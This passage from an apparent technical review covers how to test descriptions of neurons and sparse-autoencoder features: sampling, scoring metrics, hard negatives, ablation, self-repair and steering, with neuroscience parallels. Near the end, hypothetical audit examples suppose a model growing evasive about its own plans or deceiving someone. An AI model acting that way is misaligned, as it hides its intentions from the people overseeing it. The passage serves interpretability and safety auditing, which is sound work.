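Sampling each level equally makes the overall figure less precise. Its standard error here is about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because only 50 examples come from the lowest level. With 200 examples drawn at random from all activations, the standard error would be about 3 points, but on average fewer than one example would come from the top level. A researcher who mainly needs the overall figure should take more examples from the lowest level.

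The weighting follows the same principle as Lesica and colleagues' correction for skewed images, in which inputs shown more often count for less. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a related method, importance sampling, to judge descriptions of units in image networks across all inputs instead of only those that activate a unit most strongly. Choosing the most informative images for people to rate reduced the cost about 30-fold compared with choosing images uniformly.

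The researcher also needs to check the 9.9 million tokens on which the feature was inactive. If the description fits one in 200 of them, the feature should have been active on those 49,500 tokens, which outnumber the roughly 37,000 where it was active and the description fits. A random sample of 50 inactive tokens would contain no such case 78% of the time. Sampling tokens whose value was just below the threshold may reveal some of them, but the researcher will usually have to search for text that fits the description and check whether the feature is active on it.

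## Testing a description on new inputs

A description usually fits the examples it came from, because someone wrote it to fit them. Neuroscientists therefore judge a model of a neuron by how well it predicts responses to inputs they didn't use to build it. A harder test uses a different kind of input. In Theunissen and colleagues' experiment, a filter estimated from gratings predicted responses to natural films much less accurately than one estimated from other natural films.

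### The highest possible score

A neuron rarely gives the same response twice to the same image, so even a perfect model can't predict its responses exactly. Let S be the variance of the neuron's average response from one input to another, N the variance between repeats of the same input, and n the number of repeats the experimenter averages. The highest correlation any model can reach is then

ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

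If the signal variance S is 1 and the noise variance N is 3, the correlation ceiling is 0.50 for single trials and 0.89 for averages of 12 repeats. A model that correlates at 0.45 with single trials has reached 90% of its ceiling, even though 0.45 looks poor. Walker and Sinz therefore reported their network's accuracy as a share of what the noise allowed.

An AI unit has no trial noise, so N is zero and the ceiling is 1. If a description fails to predict a tenth of a unit's activity, recording noise can't be the cause. But a judge, usually a language model, has to apply the description to each new input, and it makes mistakes. A low score can therefore come from a wrong description or from the judge's errors.

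Units with known meanings can help show whether a low score comes from a wrong description or a poor judge. Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier corresponds to a class that the developers chose, such as "goldfish", so the correct description is known in advance. Oikarinen and colleagues use such neurons to compare scoring metrics. A researcher can also score the correct descriptions with a particular judge to find a practical ceiling. Shuffling the descriptions, so that each unit gets one written for another unit, gives a floor.

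### Describing monkey neurons in words

Automatic description started with AI models, but Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied it to the brain. They used digital twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons, built from the macaque recordings that Karantzas and colleagues had studied. For each neuron, the procedure was as follows:

1. The twin predicted the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and a program selected the 15 strongest and the 15 weakest.
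2. Google's model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each selected photograph.
3. Gemini read the captions, without the images, and wrote a short hypothesis about what excites the neuron. For neurons active enough at rest to show suppression, it wrote another about what suppresses them.
4. Gemini turned each hypothesis into 15 varied prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, drew a new image from each prompt.
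5. A program rotated, shifted and rescaled each new image, kept the version with the most extreme predicted response, and compared that response with the responses to the photographs.

The method uses captions because current models are better at finding what is common to 15 texts than to 15 images. To check that the captions kept enough detail, Lad and colleagues redrew photographs from their captions alone. The redrawn images resembled the originals much more than they resembled random photographs.

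The hypotheses for V1 neurons mentioned edges, contrast and spatial frequency, which neuroscientists already knew were important in V1, although nobody had told Gemini this. The hypotheses for V4 neurons combined shape, colour and texture. For example, one V4 neuron seemed to prefer glossy, round, eye-like forms with a bright highlight.

The table shows how many neurons had an extreme response to the new images. A response above the 95th percentile is stronger than the neuron's responses to 95% of the photographs.

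| Area | Target | Neurons tested | Reached with new images | Reached with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

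Suppression in V1 was much harder to describe. Lad and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Many different images may suppress a V1 neuron, so one hypothesis can't cover them all, or words may be too coarse for properties such as an exact orientation.

The comparison with random photographs needs some caution because Lad and colleagues score each neuron by its best new image. If they had also kept the best of 15 random photographs, about 54% of neurons should have passed the 95th percentile by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without any rotation. The reported figures for random photographs are far lower, so these photographs probably had fewer chances. The results for excitation would most likely hold under a stricter comparison, because luck would take only about 14% of neurons past the 99th percentile. The result for suppression in V1 is less secure, since 56.6% is close to what luck would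 give at the 5th percentile. However, 47.8% of those neurons also fell below the 1st percentile, where luck would again give only about 14%.

The experiment has two larger limits. First, all these responses are the twins' predictions, and no monkey saw the new images. Lad and colleagues kept only well-predicted neurons, using the same cut-off as Karantzas and colleagues (a correlation of 0.4), but a twin at that cut-off explains only 16% of the variance. Second, they point out that Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin probably all learned from similar photographs. The models may therefore agree about images to which the real neuron would respond differently.

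Second, a description can produce images that drive a neuron without being precise. Suppose a neuron responds to any dark, round shape on a pale background, but its description is "a glossy dark eye". Every image of a glossy dark eye would drive the neuron, so the description would pass even though it is far too narrow. A description that is too broad can also pass, because only one of the 15 images has to succeed. The program also tried rotations through the full circle, so "a vertical edge" and "a horizontal edge" would score about the same for a V1 neuron, even though preferred orientation is one of its main properties.

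Lad and colleagues have some indirect evidence of specificity. If descriptions capture what distinguishes neurons, neurons with similar responses should have similar descriptions. Across pairs of neurons, the two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, well above chance but far from perfect. A more direct test would measure each neuron's response to images made for other neurons and to ordinary photographs that fit its own description.

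### Four ways to score a description

Researchers mostly use four kinds of test to check descriptions of units in language models. In each, a judge sees the description but not the unit's activations.

| Method | The judge's task | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the unit's activation on every token | Errors on inputs that the sample leaves out |
| Detection | Say which passages activate the unit | Which word in the passage matters |
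| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit | False alarms in ordinary text |
| Generation | Write new passages that should activate the unit | Other inputs that activate it |

In simulation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the judge uses the description to predict the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so it tests whether the description captures how strongly the unit responds as well as whether it responds. Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to make a prediction for every token.

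*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reduced the computation needed for scoring with detection and fuzzing, which only require yes-or-no answers from a judge. In detection, the judge can often succeed by recognising the topic. If a unit responds to the word "dose" and the description is "medical text", the judge will correctly pick out most of the active passages. Fuzzing would expose the description as too broad, because the judge sees particular words marked and "medical text" gives no reason to prefer "dose" to "nurse".

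*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes a typical detection test. A language model reads up to 15 top-activating passages for a feature and writes a description. A second copy of the model then uses the description to sort 100 other passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share it sorts correctly.

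### Why a balanced test flatters descriptions of rare features

Half the passages in such a test activate the feature, whereas in ordinary text the share may be one in a thousand. Suppose a judge using the description correctly accepts 90% of active passages and wrongly accepts 5% of inactive ones. On the balanced test, the score is the average of 90% and 95%, or 92.5%. In a million ordinary passages, the result looks very different:

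| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says the description fits | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Judge says it doesn't fit | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The feature is active on only 900 of the 50,850 passages that seem to fit its description. Someone who used the description to predict that the feature is active would therefore be right only 1.8% of the time.

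For half of its positive predictions to be right, the judge could wrongly accept only about 0.09% of inactive passages. Fifty inactive passages are far too few to show whether a description meets this standard.

The judge's mistakes can also cause false alarms. Even with a perfect description, a judge that misreads 1% of inactive passages would produce 9,990 false alarms for every 1,000 correct predictions, so only 9% of its positive predictions would be right. Before rejecting a description for false alarms, a researcher should ask a second, more careful reader to check some of them. If this reader agrees that the passages fit the description, the description is too broad; otherwise, the first judge misread them.

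### Metrics that don't notice a wrong description

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 common metrics can tell a correct description from one that is clearly worse. They started with units whose correct concept was known, and with labels showing which inputs contain that concept. They then damaged the labels in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they removed half of the positive labels at random. This imitates a description that is too narrow.
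- In the extra-labels test, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad.

A sensible metric should give a lower score after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, for real units in image and language models and for simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than this threshold in over 90% of cases in every test. The table gives some of the results for real units.

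| Metric | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |

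Checking whether a description fits a unit's top-activating examples measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description. "Animals" would therefore get perfect recall for a neuron that responds only to pets, despite being too broad. Precision, the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit, doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, such as "pet dogs" for the same neuron. The F1 score combines the two, so a description needs both high recall and high precision to score well.

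AUC is the chance that the judge rates a random active input above a random inactive one. AUPRC is the average precision across the judge's possible thresholds for accepting an input. Cosine similarity and intersection over union were also tested and passed. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit by the number that do either. Eleven metrics failed, and the results for the remaining two were inconclusive.

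Most of the failures occur because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 100,000 inputs, and a description matches those 10 and 10 others. Half of the description's positive predictions are wrong, but its accuracy is 99.99% and its AUC is above 0.9999, because the many obviously irrelevant inputs raise both scores. Its F1 score of 0.67 reveals the problem.

The choice of test inputs can make even a good metric unreliable. Correlation passed when the inputs were a fair sample, but failed when half were from the 0.2% that activated the unit most strongly and half were random. Early simulation tests used this second kind of sample to save money. So many strong activations make correlation behave more like recall and favour descriptions that are too broad.

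In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct descriptions were known, scored each unit against a list of candidate descriptions, and measured how consistently the correct ones ranked highest. A perfect metric would get 1. Correlation did best with 0.88, and recall got 0.67. Precision got 0.80 despite failing the first experiment, probably because few of the wrong candidates were narrower versions of the right one. A metric needs to pass both experiments, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will detect every kind of bad description.

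### High scores for random models

A description can also score well when the unit reflects nothing the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions with a fuzzing test.

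In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The test didn't give everything a high score, since scores fell to nearly chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random noise in place of each occurrence of a word.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison for the model Pythia-1B. Features from the trained model had only slightly better description scores than features from a random one. The difference was much clearer in a test of how well single features could identify concepts chosen in advance, such as the topic of a news story.

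The descriptions can still be correct despite these results. A random network turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on the word "river", and "the word 'river'" describes it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models but stayed just as simple in random ones. Features that respond to one word are easy to describe, so a high average score may reflect how simple the features are more than how well anyone understands the model.

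Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they kept each feature's output direction close to a random starting point throughout training. Descriptions of these features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. The encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, could still learn, so this comparison is less damaging than it looks. A stricter version fixed the encoder weights at random values, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still a substantial share for random directions, and it agrees with what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

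A researcher can run a quick version of this control on a single unit by comparing its description with the best rule of the form "contains the word X". Even an abstract-sounding description adds nothing if it predicts the unit's activity no better than that rule does.

### Training on the test

If passages written from a description reliably activate a unit, the description identifies at least one thing the unit responds to. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to train a language model that takes an SAE feature's direction as input and describes the feature. The model first learns to imitate descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand features. Another model writes four passages from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation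 on any of the four. Further training makes the first model more likely to produce the high-scoring candidates and less likely to produce plausible ones that scored lower.

He et al. tested the system on 300 new features from each of six layers in three language models. A model wrote ten sentences from each description, and a sentence counted as a success if it reached at least half of the feature's highest recorded activation. The success rate ranged from 27% to 58% across the six layers, compared with 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 19% to 56% for the better of two sets written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The threshold is high enough that a sentence can miss it even when the description is right. Still, in most layers nearly half of the sentences written from the best descriptions failed.

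The test showed that some convincing descriptions were wrong. For example, GPT-5 had described one feature as responding to verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence full of such verbs didn't activate it at all. The trained system's description began "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'", and a sentence listing several such titles produced an activation of 12.4, more than four times the highest recorded value.

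That result doesn't show that film titles matter, because the sentence contained the word "Hates" three times. The feature might respond to the capitalised word anywhere, and writing more film titles wouldn't reveal that. Oikarinen and colleagues explain why tests of this kind favour narrow descriptions. Researchers usually compare the generated passages with ordinary text and label all the ordinary text as not fitting the description, even though some of it does. Metrics that don't penalise these missing labels also don't penalise descriptions that leave out much of what activates the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing data, then combining the two.

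Training on such a score could make descriptions even narrower. He and colleagues saw signs of this when they let the system choose among ten candidates instead of two. Its sentences activated features more often, but its descriptions became worse at predicting how a feature affects the model's output. They suggest that selecting for high activation favours specific trigger words over the feature's broader meaning.

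### Hard negatives

Random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a unit, so even a vague description can separate the two. A stricter test uses hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble those the description covers but should leave the unit inactive if the description is right. For "film titles that include the word 'Hates'", hard negatives would include "she hates Mondays" and film titles without the word. The two-by-two test for hospitals and illness uses the same idea.

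*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a good example of this kind of testing. One feature seemed to be active when the model could predict the word "board" by copying from earlier in the text. If a passage has already mentioned a "chalk board" and the word "chalk" appears again, the feature is active on the second "chalk". The researchers tested two rival descriptions:

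- The feature might respond to any repeated pair of words. They ran the model on random text that repeated itself, and the feature was active only where the next word was "board".
- The feature might be active whenever the model expects "board", for whatever reason. They wrote a sentence about a student running fingernails down a chalk…, where "board" is the obvious next word but nothing is repeated. The feature was inactive. When they changed such sentences to include the repetition, it became active.

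They also looked for passages that fit the surviving description but left the feature inactive. In these passages, the word before "board" appeared again, but "board" was clearly not the next word, often because another word was a stronger candidate for copying. So the description still needed a condition that a test with random negatives would probably not have revealed.

Writing hard negatives by hand is slow, but a program can find some of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages that activate a neighbouring feature, one with a similar output direction, but not the feature under test. If a description fits these passages as well as those that activate the tested feature, it doesn't distinguish the two features. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues count selected examples alone as weak evidence for a label, correct predictions on unseen positives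 and negatives as moderate evidence, and success against hard negatives and counterexamples as strong evidence.

### Building a test set

A useful test set needs all three kinds of input because each measures a different kind of error. The following design is for a feature active on about one passage in a thousand.

| Inputs | Number | How to choose them | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out positives | 200 | 50 from each of four activation levels | Active passages the description misses |
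| Hard negatives | 100 | Half written to break one condition of the description, half from similar features | Confusion with related concepts |
| Random inputs | 3,000 | A plain random sample, whatever the unit's activation | False alarms in ordinary text |

The passages should come from documents that weren't used to write the description, and some should come from a different kind of source. The judge should see them in random order and without group labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses different language models to write and test each description, which makes it less likely that the same error will affect both steps.

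The researcher should report the three results separately. Suppose the description fits 80% of the positives, after weighting each activation level by how common it is, and wrongly fits 30 of the 100 hard negatives and 3 of the 3,000 random inputs. The hard negatives show that the description is easily confused with something related, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researcher chose them to be difficult. That estimate has to come from the random inputs, which give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a million passages with 1,000 positives would produce 800 correct predictions and 999 false alarms, so 44% of the positive predictions would be right.

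Even 3,000 random inputs leave this figure very uncertain. With only three false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%, so between 22% and 79% of the positive predictions would be right. If precision matters, the researcher can run the judge on a much larger sample until it has labeled 200 passages as fitting the description, then count how many activate the feature. This would narrow the margin of error to about 7 percentage points either way, but the judge would have to read around 110,000 passages.

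Errors on the test passages often suggest a better description. But once the researcher has used those passages to revise the description, they are no longer new, so the revised version needs to be tested on a fresh set.

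## Checking what a unit does to the model's output

A description of a unit can pass every test on new inputs even if the unit has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the passages that mention hospitals, but every later layer gives it a weight of zero. Deleting the unit would not change the output. Tests on new inputs cannot reveal this, because they measure only the unit's own value.

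### Carrying information, being used and playing a role

Three claims about the hospital unit are easy to confuse. The unit carries information about hospitals if its value predicts whether a passage mentions one. Later computation uses the unit if changing its value changes what the model writes. The unit plays a particular role, such as making medical vocabulary more likely, only if the output changes in the way that role implies, since changing a unit that made the text more formal would also change the output.

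Hu and colleagues collect cases from neuroscience and AI in which information can be decoded from a system's activity but the system doesn't use it. Researchers can use signals from many parts of a person's visual system to decode what kind of object the person is looking at, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises it. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy in decoding a property is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

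Hu and colleagues propose principles for getting from such observations to a mechanism. Researchers should distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and whether a part matters from what it does. They should also treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, work out how the parts depend on each other, and check which findings hold when conditions change. Every step depends on how the researcher measures things. Hu and colleagues argue for these principles from past cases, but don't test whether following them leads to better conclusions. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose similar standards in their survey. They count an edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a feature's role, and ask for tests of alternative pathways before calling the evidence strong.

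### Silencing a song area in zebra finches

Neuroscientists usually test whether a brain area matters by switching it off. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed how this can mislead. An adult male zebra finch sings a fixed sequence of syllables. A brain area called HVC is thought to produce the song's timing, and a smaller area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals.

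The researchers injected a drug that silences neurons into Nif in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young finches. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not explain the change. This suggests that Nif produces part of the song.

But when they destroyed Nif permanently in five birds, the songs were close to normal as soon as singing resumed two days later. The birds had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

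To find out what happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. They analysed the four birds that had lost more than 80% of the targeted area. HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the song had reliably recovered by the second day. Losing Nif had temporarily disrupted HVC, which could function without Nif once it had adjusted. A simulation suggests that HVC's neurons became easier to excite, though other mechanisms are possible.

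Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies such information. Silencing alone can't show which kind an area is. In rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, they found that silencing the motor cortex ruined the skill, even though the skill survives permanent damage to the same area.

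Permanent damage can cause the opposite mistake. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Losing either one causes only temporary problems, but losing both causes lasting ones, so someone who damaged one area at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Behaviour can also recover without the brain working as it did before. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, finches regained their songs after researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in HVC, although the area's activity returned only partly to normal.

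### Removing a unit from a language model

Removing part of an AI model is called ablation. The basic test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its output, for example the logit of the correct next token (the score that the model converts into a probability).
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace the unit's value with zero, its average, or the value it had on another prompt.
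3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the two outputs.

For an SAE feature, the researcher should change the model's activations h by only the feature's share:

new h = h + d(z′ − z)

Here d is the feature's output direction, z its original value and z′ the replacement. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that this matters because an SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly. A researcher who substitutes its reconstruction therefore also removes whatever the SAE missed, and may attribute the resulting damage to the feature.

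A model with frozen weights can't recover over two days as the finches did, so ablation is closer to silencing than to permanent damage. But later layers can compensate within the same run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual attention heads. For example, if a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

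Many heads in later layers showed partial compensation of this kind. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda identify two causes:

- The model rescales its activations by their overall size before choosing a token. Removing a head usually makes them smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. This may account for about 30% of the compensation, a figure they consider rough.
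- Some later neurons partly cancel what a head contributes. If the head adds 1.0 and these neurons subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

Silencing Nif in the finches made it look more important than it was, but ablating an attention head can make the head look less important than it is. The size of an ablation's effect is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the model normally relies on a unit.

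Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation is the general explanation. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. They changed these neurons in steps and measured the contribution of later units to the verdict, which roughly followed a straight line:

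contribution = own + γλ

λ is 1 when the neurons have their normal values and −1 when they have the values from a matching statement with the opposite truth. The slope γ is negative for a unit that works against the neurons. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The opposition was already there before any ablation, so nothing had to switch on in response to the loss. This is good evidence for one task, but the units were chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth, and Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely.

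On the same scale, replacing a neuron's value by zero can reverse its normal signal on a true statement and exaggerate it on the false partner, even though a researcher may think of both as "removing the neuron". Suppose the neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to 5 on both statements removes the difference. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives λ = −5, which pushes the neuron three times as far towards "false" as the false statement would (a drop of 6 instead of 2). Setting it to 0 on the false statement gives λ = 5, which exaggerates the normal signal.

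### Describing a unit by the outputs it promotes

Researchers can also raise a unit's value and see what the model writes, which is a form of steering. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned this idea into descriptions of features. They used two methods:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's output direction by the table of weights that the model uses to score tokens. The result shows which tokens the feature would promote or suppress if it acted directly on the output. This takes a single matrix multiplication but leaves out the later layers, and it works less well for features in early layers.
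- **TokenChange** runs 32 short random prompts with and without the feature fixed at a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. This includes the later layers.

In both cases, a language model reads the most affected tokens and writes a description. To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues let the model continue openings such as "I think" while they raised the feature's activation, and again while they raised that of each of two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on outputs usually did better on this test than those based on top-activating examples, but usually did worse at predicting which inputs activate the feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results overall.

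One feature was active on text about business competition but promoted words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest alone. Of 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, 41 had similar input and output descriptions. For 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For another 23, the output description was more general, and for 13 there was no clear relation.

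Output descriptions can also help find activating inputs that a corpus lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never been active in a reference corpus and wrote prompts based on the tokens those features promoted. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those from its MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and one other token, so they don't show that the features would activate in ordinary text.

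### An agent that links inputs to outputs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent called DAFI that describes what activates a feature, what output the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. If a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", DAFI would describe its function as turning mentions of cats into affectionate language. Each part of the description has its own test.

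| Hypothesis | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't | 80% correct on each |
| Output | The share of promoted tokens (by logit gain) that the description covers, minus a penalty for covering suppressed tokens | 0.5 |
| Function | A judge rates how well the evidence supports the link, from 1 to 5 | 4 |

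When a hypothesis fails, DAFI uses the errors to choose what to change. If too many similar prompts activate the feature, it might add an exclusion to the input hypothesis. If the output hypothesis fails, it might raise the feature in a different context or by a different amount. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds, and it stores successful repairs as guidance for later features.

On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's average input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent, SAGE. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The output comparison is uneven because DAFI could use the score to revise its answer repeatedly, while TokenChange had one attempt and used less than a hundredth as many tokens. When DAFI was given stored guidance from practice on 120 other features, the share of new features that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92%. On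 a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, the output score was only 49.0% even with this guidance.

For 215 features, both the input and output descriptions passed. Liu and colleagues classed the two descriptions as equivalent for only 29.3% of these features. For 63.7%, the meanings were different but related, as when a feature active on "tourism" promoted "Malibu" and "Kauai". They found no supported connection for the remaining 7.0%, including a feature that was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

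The functional score is the weakest of the three. Two researchers who rated 40 features largely agreed with the judge, but they and the judge were assessing an explanation of evidence already collected. A language model can probably invent a sensible link between many pairs of topics. A harder test would use the explanation to predict something new. According to DAFI, one feature makes words such as "apply" more likely after mentions of eligibility. If so, setting the feature to zero in a passage about who qualifies for a grant should make "apply" less likely.

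### When the two descriptions disagree

An auditor shouldn't take a disagreement between the input and output descriptions as proof that either is wrong, since most of the features DAFI examined had different input and output meanings. If each description passes its own test, the auditor should keep both, using the input description to predict when the feature will be active and the output description to predict what might change if someone suppresses it.

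The mislabelled "espionage fiction" unit from earlier shows why both matter. If increasing its activation made the model more evasive about its own plans, the harmless label would no longer be reassuring, and the auditor should look for other inputs that activate the unit. A feature active on passages about deception might instead make words such as "court" and "fraud" more likely. That would fit a model reading about deception, but the feature could also be active when the model deceives someone.

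A failed attempt at steering is also weak evidence. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activity closely matches their associated tokens are relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant. An auditor who suppresses a "deception" feature and sees no change may have chosen a feature that detects deception without controlling it. One output label also does not always cover everything a feature does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that even a feature tied to a fact can affect several directions in the output at once. If no tested explanation connects the two descriptions, the auditor should record the feature's role as unknown.

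### Pushing a unit beyond its natural range

A synthetic input can drive a unit to values that ordinary inputs never produce, and steering can do the same directly. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. They show that common interventions often produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

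A small example shows how this can produce a convincing false result. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, but would change the answer if it became 1. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1), which separates true from false statements perfectly. Replacing a false statement's value along this direction with a true statement's value changes the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the answer changes. The edit works only because it sets the second activation to 1, which never happens on real inputs, so the model does not use this direction to produce its normal answers.

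Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this sort in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions relied on them. The distance between edited and natural activations was a poor guide to which interventions did. A better test limited later neurons to the values they have in natural runs with the same answer, and checked how much of the effect survived. This test worked well when individual neurons left their usual range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

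In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task, but in that case the search for effective directions could not use the ones that carried the real signal. That restriction makes false successes more likely, so the 30% figure should not be used as an estimate for ordinary steering.

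Other work suggests that the effect of steering isn't proportional to its strength. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull slightly altered activations back towards natural ones, and that steering works when it pushes them into a different natural region. If so, a small push might do nothing and a slightly larger one might change the output completely. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models how stronger steering makes the output less reliable as activations move away from natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, that steering along a curve fitted to natural activations gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line.

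A practical way to check a unit's effect is to vary it within its natural range, in passages where it is normally active, and compare the result with equally large changes to random features. If a feature never exceeds 10 on ordinary text and affects the output only at 50, setting it to 50 doesn't show what it normally does. Requiring edited activations to match those from a real prompt exactly would be too strict, because even a tiny, harmless difference breaks the match. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steered activations almost never match exactly.

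### What exact control leaves open

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI models allow more access and control than biology does. A researcher can change one number, rerun the same prompt, and restore the model exactly. Many of the controls in the finch experiments are unnecessary here, because no drug can spread into neighbouring areas and no animal has to recover from surgery.

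But the researcher still has to choose what to put in the unit's place, and that choice affects the rest of the model. Exact control also doesn't reveal whether another unit can do the same job. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which activity that prepares a movement recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor area, but not after they silenced both sides. This suggested that either side could maintain the activity and help restore it in the other. To find such backups in a model, a researcher has to remove units together. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million possible pairs, so the researcher needs a hypothesis about which ones to test.

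## Using unit descriptions in a safety audit

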